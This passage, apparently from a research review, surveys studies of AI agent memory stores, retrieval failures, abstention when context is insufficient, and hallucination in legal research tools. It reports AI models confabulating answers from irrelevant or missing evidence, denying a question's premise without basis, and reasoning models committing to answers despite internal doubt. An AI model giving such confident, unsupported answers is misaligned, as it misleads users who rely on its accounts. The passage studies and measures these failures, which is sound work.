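A store can also contain claims that nobody made, and a search returns them as readily as true ones. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) of Meta studied a pipeline that fills a new user's memory from their existing content before the first conversation. Such pipelines save everything they extract by default. They ran the pipeline on 100 synthetic personas, which let them compare each claim with the complete source. It produced 4,715 candidate claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the source supported 77.9% of those about the user's values and beliefs and 96.2% of the rest.

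The gap makes sense because a claim about someone's values usually takes more inference. Under the judge's instructions, a model can infer an interest from a pattern of behaviour, but it needs evidence of the principle itself to infer a value. For example, ten photographs of mountain trails show that someone enjoys hiking, but not that they care about conservation.

The extraction models also give each claim a confidence score, so a pipeline could drop every claim below some threshold. Owolabi and colleagues compared one threshold for all claims with a threshold for values alone. They used some of the personas to set each threshold at the level that gave the highest share of supported claims while keeping at least 80% of the candidates, then applied it to the remaining personas. When the pipeline saved every candidate, 7.8% of its records lacked support. The single threshold reduced this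 to 6.2%, and the threshold for values alone reduced it to 4.0%.

The single threshold also discarded many more facts worth keeping. It lowered the share of notable source facts in the store from 85.3% to 70.3%, whereas applying the threshold only to values lowered it to 83.3%. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to match facts to claims by their wording.

The second policy, which Owolabi and colleagues describe as "a stricter bar on values alone", was stricter than that phrase suggests. Values made up 21.5% of the candidates, and the policy removed 19.7% of all candidates without touching any other category, so it must have dropped about nine in ten claims about values. For this pipeline, the finding comes close to advice not to save inferred values at all.

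The measured size of the problem also depends on which model is the judge. Gemini rated 84.0% of the 194 claims about values as supported, while GPT-5 rated 62.4% of the same claims as supported. Their ratings nearly matched on the other claims. Claims about values had the lowest support rate under both judges, so that ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap between categories.

Unsupported records matter because an agent that reads one later seldom has a reason to doubt it. Owolabi and colleagues, citing Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), say that agents act on a record's stored confidence without rechecking its source. Kwon's paper is about how consolidation, the merging and rewriting of records as they accumulate, turns hearsay into confident facts. For example, if a user says "Priya thinks the trail may be closed" and a model shortens this to "The trail is closed", the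 record no longer shows that the claim came from Priya or that she was unsure. An agent can recover those details only if the record links back to the original message.

### How much the search finds

HaluMem has no separate score for search. Chen, Niu and colleagues left it out because search rarely involves a model generating text and so rarely introduces hallucinations. But search can lose facts, and Yuan and colleagues designed their study to show how much this matters.

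They combined their three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching: embeddings, BM25 keyword search, and a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 chooses the best records from the other two. Each search returned five records. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, excluding those designed to have no answer. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| What the system stores | Embedding search | BM25 | Hybrid |
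|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation in three-turn chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| One-paragraph session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

On average, accuracy varies by 20 points with the search method. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the writing method at only 3 to 8 points and conclude that search matters most. Their table supports this less clearly, because the writing method changes accuracy by 7.8 points with embedding search, 7.8 with the hybrid and 13.3 with BM25.

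Most of the difference between search methods comes from BM25 doing badly. Moving from embedding search to the hybrid adds between 3.2 and 5.1 points, which is less than the difference between writing methods in either column. A developer who already uses embeddings and stores facts or summaries would gain slightly more from keeping the raw conversation than from adding a reranker. Storing raw chunks also requires no model calls. However, raw chunks take up more of the prompt, and Yuan and colleagues note that the advantage of raw chunks may shrink when prompt space is limited.

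A model then sorted the wrong answers into three groups. A retrieval failure means the search didn't supply enough information. A utilization failure means the search returned at least one relevant record but GPT-5-mini still answered incorrectly. A hallucination, in this study, is an answer that contradicts the retrieved records. Across the nine combinations, retrieval failures affected 11.4% to 46.3% of all questions, utilization failures 3.9% to 8.1%, and hallucinations 0.4% to 1.4%.

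The last figure leaves out some confabulation. If the model invents an answer from five irrelevant records, the answer contradicts none of them, so the judge classifies the mistake as a retrieval failure. The prompt encouraged such answers. It told the model to say when the memories were insufficient, "but still try your best based on what's available".

Retrieval failure here still includes unsaved facts, but the raw chunks preserve the wording of the conversation, so comparing against them roughly separates unsaved facts from failed searches. With hybrid search, retrieval failed on 11.4% of questions over raw chunks, 15.1% over extracted facts and 18.2% over summaries. The extra 4 to 7 points suggest how much information was lost in extracting and summarising. This is only an estimate, because retrieving five whole-session summaries is not directly comparable to retrieving five short chunks.

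Even successful searches returned mostly irrelevant text. The highest share of relevant records was 29.4%, or about one and a half out of five, with raw chunks and the hybrid. The share of relevant records had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across the nine combinations.

### Looking for the missing fact in the store

Someone has to check the store to tell whether a missing fact was never saved or was saved but not retrieved. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this for MemForest and six other systems, all using Qwen3-30B. They sampled 100 questions each from LongMemEval and LoCoMo, took the wrong answers for which the context didn't contain the evidence, and checked whether the evidence was in the store.

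| System | What it stores | Wrong answers without the evidence | Not found in the store | Stored but not delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 83 | 49 | 34 |
| MemoryOS | Raw turns, summaries and a user profile | 56 | 5 | 51 |
| LightMem (LoCoMo only) | Extracted facts, merged later | 38 | 7 | 31 |
| MemPalace | Nearly verbatim history | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Zep, run locally | Raw messages and a graph of facts | 25 | 0 | 25 |
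| EverMemOS | Episodes drawn from the conversation | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| MemForest | Extracted facts and short pieces of dialogue | 11 | 6 | 5 |

MemPalace and Zep keep the conversation more or less word for word, so all their errors here came after the write step. Mem0 keeps only what it extracts, and in 59% of its cases the evidence was missing from memory. In a larger trace of 600 questions, Mem0 had never stored the evidence for 23.8%. That is a smaller loss than HaluMem suggests, perhaps because HaluMem counts every listed fact, while benchmark questions tend to be about the important ones, which Mem0 saves more often.

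Chen, Zhang and colleagues checked each store for the evidence by running a keyword search, reranking the results with embeddings and showing a judge at most 30 records. Some of the evidence they marked as not found may have been in the store.

The judge also missed evidence in the answering model's context. In the same check on correct answers, it reported missing support in 28.6% to 36.8% of cases for Mem0, MemoryOS and LightMem, and in 5.2% to 11.8% for the others. A few of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the totals for the first three systems are probably too high. MemForest's own developers ran the audit, and MemForest has the fewest errors in it. Another 186 answers across the seven systems were wrong even though the evidence had reached the context.

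In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model read the whole memory store, which avoided the problem of searching it. They simulated 50 users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, such as a preference for blunt feedback or an early experience that still affects the user's decisions. For each characteristic, they wrote a task that would give the user a reason to reveal it, without naming it in the request. An agent helped with the tasks and saved what it learned. GPT-5.4-mini then tried to reconstruct each characteristic twice, first from the whole store and then from the five records the system's own search returned.

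The model recovered 66.1% of the characteristics that users had revealed when it had Mem0's whole store, and 47.8% when it relied on Mem0's search. The corresponding figures were 65.5% and 57.1% for A-MEM, and 67.1% and 50.6% for a plain store of every turn, searched with embeddings.

The whole-store results are surprisingly close after HaluMem. On this test, Mem0's extraction lowered the result by only about one percentage point compared with storing everything. The conversations were short, at about two and a half turns per task, which probably made the write step easier than in HaluMem. Even with the plain store, which holds every word the user said, the model failed on a third of the characteristics, because users only hinted at them and the model couldn't always put the hints together.

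The search caused a much larger loss. When the model had to use it, the number of characteristics recovered from Mem0 fell from 961 to 628, or about 65% of what the store could support. The equivalent figures were 69% for the plain store and 81% for A-MEM. These ratios are only rough estimates of retrieval recall, because they also depend on how well the model interprets what it reads.

One-off events were the hardest to recover. Using search, Mem0 scored 0.24 out of 1 on them and 0.74 on preferences about how the assistant should help. Ma and colleagues think these events are hard because the system has to keep each one together with its consequence, as with Priya's injury and the cancelled hike.

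The rates depend on an automatic judgement of whether the user had revealed each characteristic. People who checked a sample agreed with that judgement in 71 of 86 cases. None of the memory losses affected how well the agents did at the time, and an agent with no memory completed 99.9% of the tasks.

### Facts that a question only implies

In Ma and colleagues' test, the search query was about the characteristic it was meant to find. *Keep It InMind* tests questions that give no such clue. Its benchmark, InMind, has 125 tasks, each with a personal fact and two questions. In one task, the user has a tree-nut allergy. The direct question asks what the user is allergic to, and the indirect one asks for a macaron recipe, which normally calls for almond flour. The researchers put each fact in the middle of a long chat history, continued the chat for another 38 sessions, and then asked both questions.

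A-MEM, using the larger of two embedding models, answered every direct question correctly. On indirect questions, the fact reached the context in 12.0% of cases, and the answer took account of it in 9.6%. With the smaller embedding model, the fact reached the context in 2.4% of cases. For each of the six memory systems, at most 14.4% of answers to indirect questions took account of the fact.

GPT-5-mini could usually make the connection when the fact was placed directly in its context, using it in 84.0% of its answers. Plain embedding search over the raw history retrieved the fact in 6.4% of cases, yet 16.0% of the answers were right, presumably because the model sometimes gives a general warning about allergens even without the fact.

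These figures don't show how often the problem comes up in ordinary use. The researchers started with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 because the fact resembled the question so closely that a search had a good chance of finding it, which left the kind of question that similarity search handles worst. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, and the scoring doesn't penalise needless warnings.

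Repeated searching helped little. A-RAG, an agent that can take up to fifteen search steps per question, got no higher than 7.2%. Suppose a user once mentioned having a cat and now asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but a search for "lilies" or "dangers to this user" won't find the cat. The agent would have to think of cats by itself and search the memory store for one, then do the same for toddlers and anyone else that lilies might harm.

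The researchers also tried a much simpler design with no search. After every session, GPT-5-mini rewrote a profile of at most 200 lines, and the software placed the whole profile in the prompt. This raised accuracy on the indirect questions to 68.8%, and accuracy on the direct ones was 98.4%.

A profile only helps with facts that stay in it. MemoryOS also puts a user profile in every prompt, but the fact needed to answer the indirect question reached the context in at most 7.2% of cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues followed MemoryOS's profile rewrites and found one way that a profile can lose facts. Of 324 rewrites, 315 reached the profile's 2,000-token limit, after which new facts pushed out old ones. In the profile they traced version by version, 87% of the facts that had ever entered it were missing from the final version.

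## What models do when retrieved text does not contain the answer

A failed search often returns text about the right subject. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. One passage explains that the room was at CERN. Another explains that a 404 error means a server can't find a page, perhaps because someone mistyped the address. Both passages are relevant, but only the first contains the answer.

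Under the definition in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), only the first passage is sufficient. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text doesn't qualify. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

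The answer A′ doesn't have to be true. For example, the record "The user is hiking on Saturday" is sufficient for the question "What am I doing on Saturday?" even if the record is outdated. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that a system can apply the test while running, without being given the right answer. A sufficiency check therefore can't detect outdated records.

### Building and checking the rater

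Joren and colleagues labeled contexts in bulk by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model reads the question and the context and lists the smaller questions it would have to answer, including any about assumptions hidden in the original. It works through them and outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is not.

People labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Many were deliberately hard, with text that named the right person or thing but left out the answer. Gemini agreed with the human labels on 93.0% of the pairs when given a worked example and 87.0% without one. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 80.9%, but an agent couldn't use that method because it doesn't have the correct answer.

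The 93% figure may not hold for the main experiments. They used questions from FreshQA, Musique and HotpotQA, but only FreshQA contributed to the 115 pairs. Musique questions require a model to combine two to four facts. Each question comes with 20 passages that should contain those facts, yet the rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Either the passages leave gaps or the rater is too strict about answers that take several steps.

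### Correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers

The 115 pairs give the cleanest results because people labeled whether the context was sufficient. It was sufficient for 63 pairs and insufficient for 52. The table gives percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
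| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but they gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of them. Claude had by far the fewest wrong answers when the context was sufficient but the second most when it wasn't. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each is worth about two percentage points, and small differences between models on those questions mean little.

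In the best-known result from this work, Gemma's rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context, according to Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the paper. They don't name the dataset, but Musique is the only one consistent with the paper's other numbers. On HotpotQA, Gemma answered 37.9% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, so at most 62.1% of its answers could be wrong. FreshQA has about 102 questions with insufficient context, and no whole number of wrong answers would give 66.1%. Musique has 277, and 183 wrong answers would round to 66.1%.

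The two percentages also cover different sets of questions. The 10.2% is a share of all 500 Musique questions, or 51 wrong answers, while the 66.1% is a share of the 277 with insufficient context. Even if all 51 of the earlier errors were among those 277, Gemma would have been wrong on only 18.4% of them without any text. The increase may therefore be smaller than it looks, but it is still very large. Gemma also did poorly on Musique when the context was sufficient, answering only 23.3% of those questions correctly.

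### Does any context make a model more confident?

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence and make it answer when it should abstain. They report that Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% with retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. It isn't clear which questions these figures cover. With retrieval, Claude answered more than half the questions correctly on each of the three datasets, so it can't have abstained on 52% of any of them.

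Retrieval is supposed to make some questions answerable, so a model isn't necessarily at fault for abstaining less often when it has retrieved text. To show a fault, we need cases where the text didn't help and the model answered anyway. For example, Gemma answered 211 of the 277 Musique questions with insufficient context and got 28 of those 211 right, about 13%.

GPT-4o was an exception. It answered 61.4% of the same 277 questions correctly, so most of its attempts were right. Joren and colleagues examined correct answers like these and found several reasons for them. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a fair chance. In other cases, the text supplied one link and the model knew the rest. For example, one question requires knowing that the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The text describes the game and names Walt Disney as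 the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer the connection. Sometimes the rater was wrong. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, though some remained when they excluded questions the model could answer without any text.

The retrieved text probably made the models more likely to answer, but for GPT-4o that was often useful. The experiment can't show that confidence was the cause, because it compared the models' answers but didn't measure their confidence before and after reading.

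Most of these benefits don't apply to an agent's memory. GPT-4o may have learned from training which actress played a part in a sitcom, but it can't have learned why a particular user called off a hike. This test would also count a lucky guess about the user as correct, even though the guess would be a confabulation.

### Selective generation

Models can answer correctly without sufficient context, so making them abstain whenever the rater labels the context insufficient would throw away some correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, a method they call selective generation.

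1. The model answers the question and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and have the model judge each one five times. For commercial models, where that would cost too much, they ask once for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and keep the higher.
2. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole context if any one piece is sufficient.
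3. A logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, combines the two signals into one score.
4. The system gives the answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains if it doesn't.

With c for confidence and s for the sufficiency label (1 or 0), the score can be written as the estimated chance that the answer is right:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s))

The regression estimates the weights a, b and d. The example below applies it to three questions, using invented weights of −2, 3 and 1.

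| Question | Confidence c | Sufficient s | Estimated chance p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did we call off the hike?" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.69 |
| "What did the dentist tell me?" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
| "Which country is Marseille in?" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers the questions about the hike and Marseille and abstains on the one about the dentist. Confidence alone couldn't separate the hike question from the dentist question, and the sufficiency label alone would have blocked the answer about Marseille. If the threshold is raised to 0.68, the system answers only the hike question.

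A developer therefore has to trade coverage, the share of questions the system answers, against selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Joren and colleagues report that, at the same coverage, using the sufficiency label along with confidence improved selective accuracy by 2% to 10% over using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. If those are percentage points, that is three or four fewer wrong answers for every 100 questions asked. Gemma gained over 10% on HotpotQA, but only at the settings where it answered the fewest questions.

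Adding the sufficiency label did not help Gemma on Musique, because the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy on the dataset, which lets confidence alone predict most of its errors. FLAMe's method may also have contributed, because it judges each piece of text separately and Musique questions require combining facts from several pieces. If one piece names a person's mother and another gives the mother's birthplace, neither is sufficient by itself, so FLAMe labels the context insufficient even though the two pieces together answer the question.

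They also tried to train a model to abstain. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. For one version they chose these examples at random, and for the other they chose from examples with insufficient context. Both versions abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the original model. On Musique, the original abstained on 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% wrongly, while the fine-tuned versions abstained on 1.2% and 2.2% and answered about 75% wrongly. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA.

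Fine-tuning increased abstention only compared with a third version, which learned from real answers alone and never abstained. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept whichever checkpoint gave the most correct answers. This may also have reduced abstention, since that rule does not reward saying "I don't know".

### Newer models and reasoning training

These models all date from 2024. Since then, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that this training often makes models worse at noticing missing evidence. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. They made some of the others by deleting everything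 before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

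Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training models with rewards for correct final answers pushes them to commit to an answer. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, and found that it abstained less often after the stage that used such rewards. But the case closest to failed recall is a question whose context lacks a necessary detail, and abstention on those questions fell sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned from example answers. Few of those examples may have included a question with missing context.

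The reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, a prompt or further training may help them do so. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain when they should, without making them much more likely to abstain on answerable questions. The researchers don't think such a prompt solves the underlying problem.

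Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the comparison to six model families and again finds that reasoning models abstain less well than their ordinary versions. The reasoning models also wrote at length on questions they should have declined. The paper proposes rewarding models for reasoning efficiently.

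In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B, on reasoning over retrieved text, as a memory agent does. None of the results above covers this situation. The text came from a wiki about the game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that can be answered from that version and 300 about things that appeared in the wiki later. For example, one of the 300 is about how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The answer is 4, but the retrieved passages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

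Asked how many points copper horse armor provides, Gemma 4 replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3, with reasoning on, replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model had no basis for denying that the item existed. An agent makes the same mistake with personal memories if it finds no record of a dentist appointment and tells the user there wasn't one.

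In *DeclineCraft*, models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. This is evidence against the idea that any context makes a model more likely to answer. Joren and colleagues' results may differ because Claude and Gemini abstained on most of their questions even without retrieval, so retrieval could hardly make them more cautious, whereas the models in *DeclineCraft* seldom abstained without it. A retrieved list of four kinds of horse armor may also have helped the model abstain by showing that copper was not among them.

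Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, without changing the weights. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models and increased it in none. With retrieved text, the effect varied from model to model. Models that stopped abstaining mostly denied the question's premise instead, and the findings about reasoning changed when the researchers counted those denials as abstentions. The prompt also didn't include a warning that the game might contain newer items, which could have prevented some denials. The evidence that reasoning harms abstention is therefore fairly good for questions asked without any text, but weak for an agent that has just read its search results.

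Fine-tuning for abstention can work better than it did with Mistral, but it can also make a model decline many questions it could answer. Trust-Align 3B, trained to abstain when documents don't support an answer, did so correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for a standard Qwen model of the same size. But it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also reports that many models made plausible claims without evidence, while some, such as the small Llama 3.1 8B, tended to decline questions that the text did answer. Selective generation has the same trade-off, but a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model.

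Misleading text is harder still. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test for small models in which the researchers replace the answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and expect the model to abstain. The altered passage is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so their rater should accept it. Two of the five methods in the test also have the model answer without the passage, so that it can compare the two answers. This could expose a false claim about a capital city, but it wouldn't help with a false record of when the user's hike is, because the model knows about the hike only from the record.

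### Searching again for the missing record

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agent memory. In one LongMemEval conversation, a user asked how many days a remote shutter release for a camera took to arrive. The user had mentioned ordering it on 5 February and, in another session, receiving it on 10 February. The search returned the memory of the order and other memories about photography, but the memory of the arrival ranked too low to be included. The agent replied about selling an old tripod.

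Each record in that result was relevant, and more records about photography wouldn't have helped. Unlike relevance, sufficiency depends on the whole set of records. Li and colleagues therefore try to build a sufficient set with a method they call Budgeted Flat Reconstruction. It is "flat" because it searches the original conversation turns without first organising them into a graph.

In the first stage, a search returns about 50 candidates, while an ordinary search might return ten. A language model breaks the question into requirements, such as the order date and the arrival date. Software uses these requirements to cut the candidates to 20 or fewer, and the model picks the smallest group that covers every requirement. The software then finds the conversation turns that group came from.

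The first stage can't recover a record that the search missed, so the second stage searches again and adds only records it doesn't already have. It stops after three rounds, six searches or 30 new records. One version repeats the original question each time and takes the next eight results. The other also searches for the first person named in the question and for records from the same session as the most recently found record. In the shutter example, the first stage still missed the arrival, but the second stage found it and the agent answered "5 days".

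The table shows results on LongMemEval in percent. The first three rows show simplified versions of other systems. In MRAgent, a model chooses its own search tools.

| Method | Answers judged correct | Sets judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, simplified | 72.4 | 48.0 |
| A-MEM, simplified | 68.6 | 38.0 |
| MRAgent, simplified | 71.4 | 56.0 |
| First stage only | 70.4 | 48.0 |
| Both stages, same question repeated | 81.6 | 63.0 |
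| Both stages, three kinds of search | 82.2 | 65.0 |

The gain comes from the second stage. The first stage alone did worse than the simplified Mem0, and repeating the question did nearly as well as the more elaborate search. So most of the benefit came from reading further down the list of results, which MemGPT could already do but often didn't. Scores on questions about timing improved most, from 65.4% with the simplified Mem0 to 84.2%.

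Part of the gain may come from giving the answering model more to read. On LoCoMo, the version that repeats the question passed 34 turns to the answering model, while the simplified MRAgent passed about 12. The comparison is also weak evidence about the real products, since "Mem0" here is a keyword search over raw conversation turns. On 81 LoCoMo questions, the full MRAgent, with its own graph of memories, got 95.1% right and the repeated-question version got 81.5%.

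Although 82.2% of answers were correct, only 65.0% had a sufficient set of evidence. The judge's instructions to grade generously probably explain some of the difference, and good guesses from partial evidence may explain more. The models that judged sufficiency were given the correct answer for comparison. A working agent never has that answer, so the method stops at a fixed budget rather than when it has enough evidence. Li and colleagues tried versions that used the evidence found so far to guide the search, including one that could stop early, but they did no better than the fixed schedule.

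After the extra searches, about a third of the sets were still insufficient, so the answering model would have needed to abstain on some questions. The second stage can help only if the missing record exists, and Li and colleagues left LoCoMo's unanswerable questions out of their sample. *DeclineCraft* includes questions for which no such record exists. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4% on average, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. There was little accuracy to gain because the first search had already found the right passage for 91% of those questions. Thakur and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new queries from that of the additional text. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube,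 then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

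## Whether retrieval reduces confabulation in practice

Gemma gave far more wrong answers when it read insufficient text than when it read nothing. That comparison covers only failed searches, and many searches succeed. Retrieval reduces confabulation overall only if it prevents more errors than it causes, and the result can change with how researchers count errors.

### Three ways to count errors

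Researchers can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions they asked, or by the number the system answered. They can also count the answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, whether or not those answers are true. The table gives hypothetical results for three systems on the same 100 questions.

| | No retrieval | Retrieval, often declines to answer | Retrieval from outdated records |
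|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 36 | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong per question asked | 36% | 20% | 45% |
| Wrong per question answered | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers the retrieved text doesn't support | – | 10 (25%) | 9 (10%) |

The system that often declines makes fewer errors in total than the model without retrieval, but a smaller share of the answers it gives are right. The system with outdated records looks better than the one that often declines if researchers only check answers against the retrieved text, but it gives the most wrong answers because it accurately repeats facts that are no longer true.

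Unsupported answers come closest to confabulation, because an agent that repeats an outdated record is wrong but still has a basis for its answer.

Two of these measures move in opposite directions in HaluMem. Chen and colleagues found that Mem0 gave slightly fewer wrong answers per question when its store was nearly empty. But as a share of correct and wrong answers combined, wrong answers rose from 27% to 38%.

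### Legal research tools and GPT-4

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial products that search a legal database before they answer: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, which answered from its training alone. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were then.

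They registered their 202 questions publicly before the tests began. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that had recently changed or differs between courts, and 30 were about simple facts of a case, such as the year of the decision. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels by absorbing it.

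Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. They count it as incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or gives a correct answer without a citation. Under this definition, a tool can hallucinate while following its retrieved text closely. For example, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law. It cited a real case that described the test, but the Supreme Court had since overturned the decision behind the test.

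The researchers graded the responses by hand. A second grader, working separately on a sample of 48 responses, agreed with 85.4% of the labels. The last column below shows the number of hallucinations divided by the number of responses not graded incomplete.

| System | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 98 (49%) | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) | 47% |
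| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 34 (17%) | 37 (18%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 66 (33%) | 51 (25%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 34 (17%) | 128 (63%) | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions asked than GPT-4 did. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites these rates as evidence that legal tools with retrieval substantially outperform general-purpose models. Among complete responses, however, only Lexis+ AI had a clearly lower hallucination rate than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% rate per question as Lexis+ AI because it gave complete responses to only 74 questions, and it hallucinated on nearly half of those. It searches articles by the company's own lawyers and has no access to cases or statutes. Westlaw's tool gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4 did without a database.

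The comparison with GPT-4 has two weaknesses. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", and asked it to cite case law, which it could only do from memory. Both instructions probably raised its hallucination rate, so retrieval may reduce hallucination less than the table suggests. The tools may also differ from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval. Westlaw's appears to run on GPT-4, but the company hasn't published how it works.

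Answer length can also affect the hallucination rate, because a single false statement makes the whole response count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so counting errors per claim might narrow the gap between their rates.

### The questions where retrieval helped

Magesh and colleagues also published counts for each type of question. Each cell in this table lists the number of hallucinations, followed by the number of incomplete responses.

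| Questions | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes, splits between courts and local rules (40) | 27 / 1 | 6 / 5 | 15 / 9 | 13 / 24 |
| Who wrote a court's opinion (10) | 9 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 9 | 1 / 9 |
| Well-established rules (20) | 1 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| False premises (22) | 2 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 20 |

Retrieval helped most with recent or local law, which a model is unlikely to have learned correctly in training. On the ten questions about who wrote an opinion, it mainly stopped the tools from guessing. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of them. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw didn't hallucinate on any, but Lexis+ AI gave only three accurate answers and Westlaw only one. A memory agent should also avoid guessing when it lacks a record.

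Retrieval can have the opposite effect on questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use. GPT-4, without retrieval, hallucinated on one of 20 such questions, while Westlaw's retrieval-based tool hallucinated on nine. GPT-4 already answered most of them correctly, so retrieval had few errors to correct and could still introduce new ones. But Lexis+ AI, which also uses retrieval, answered all 20 accurately, so the harm isn't inevitable.

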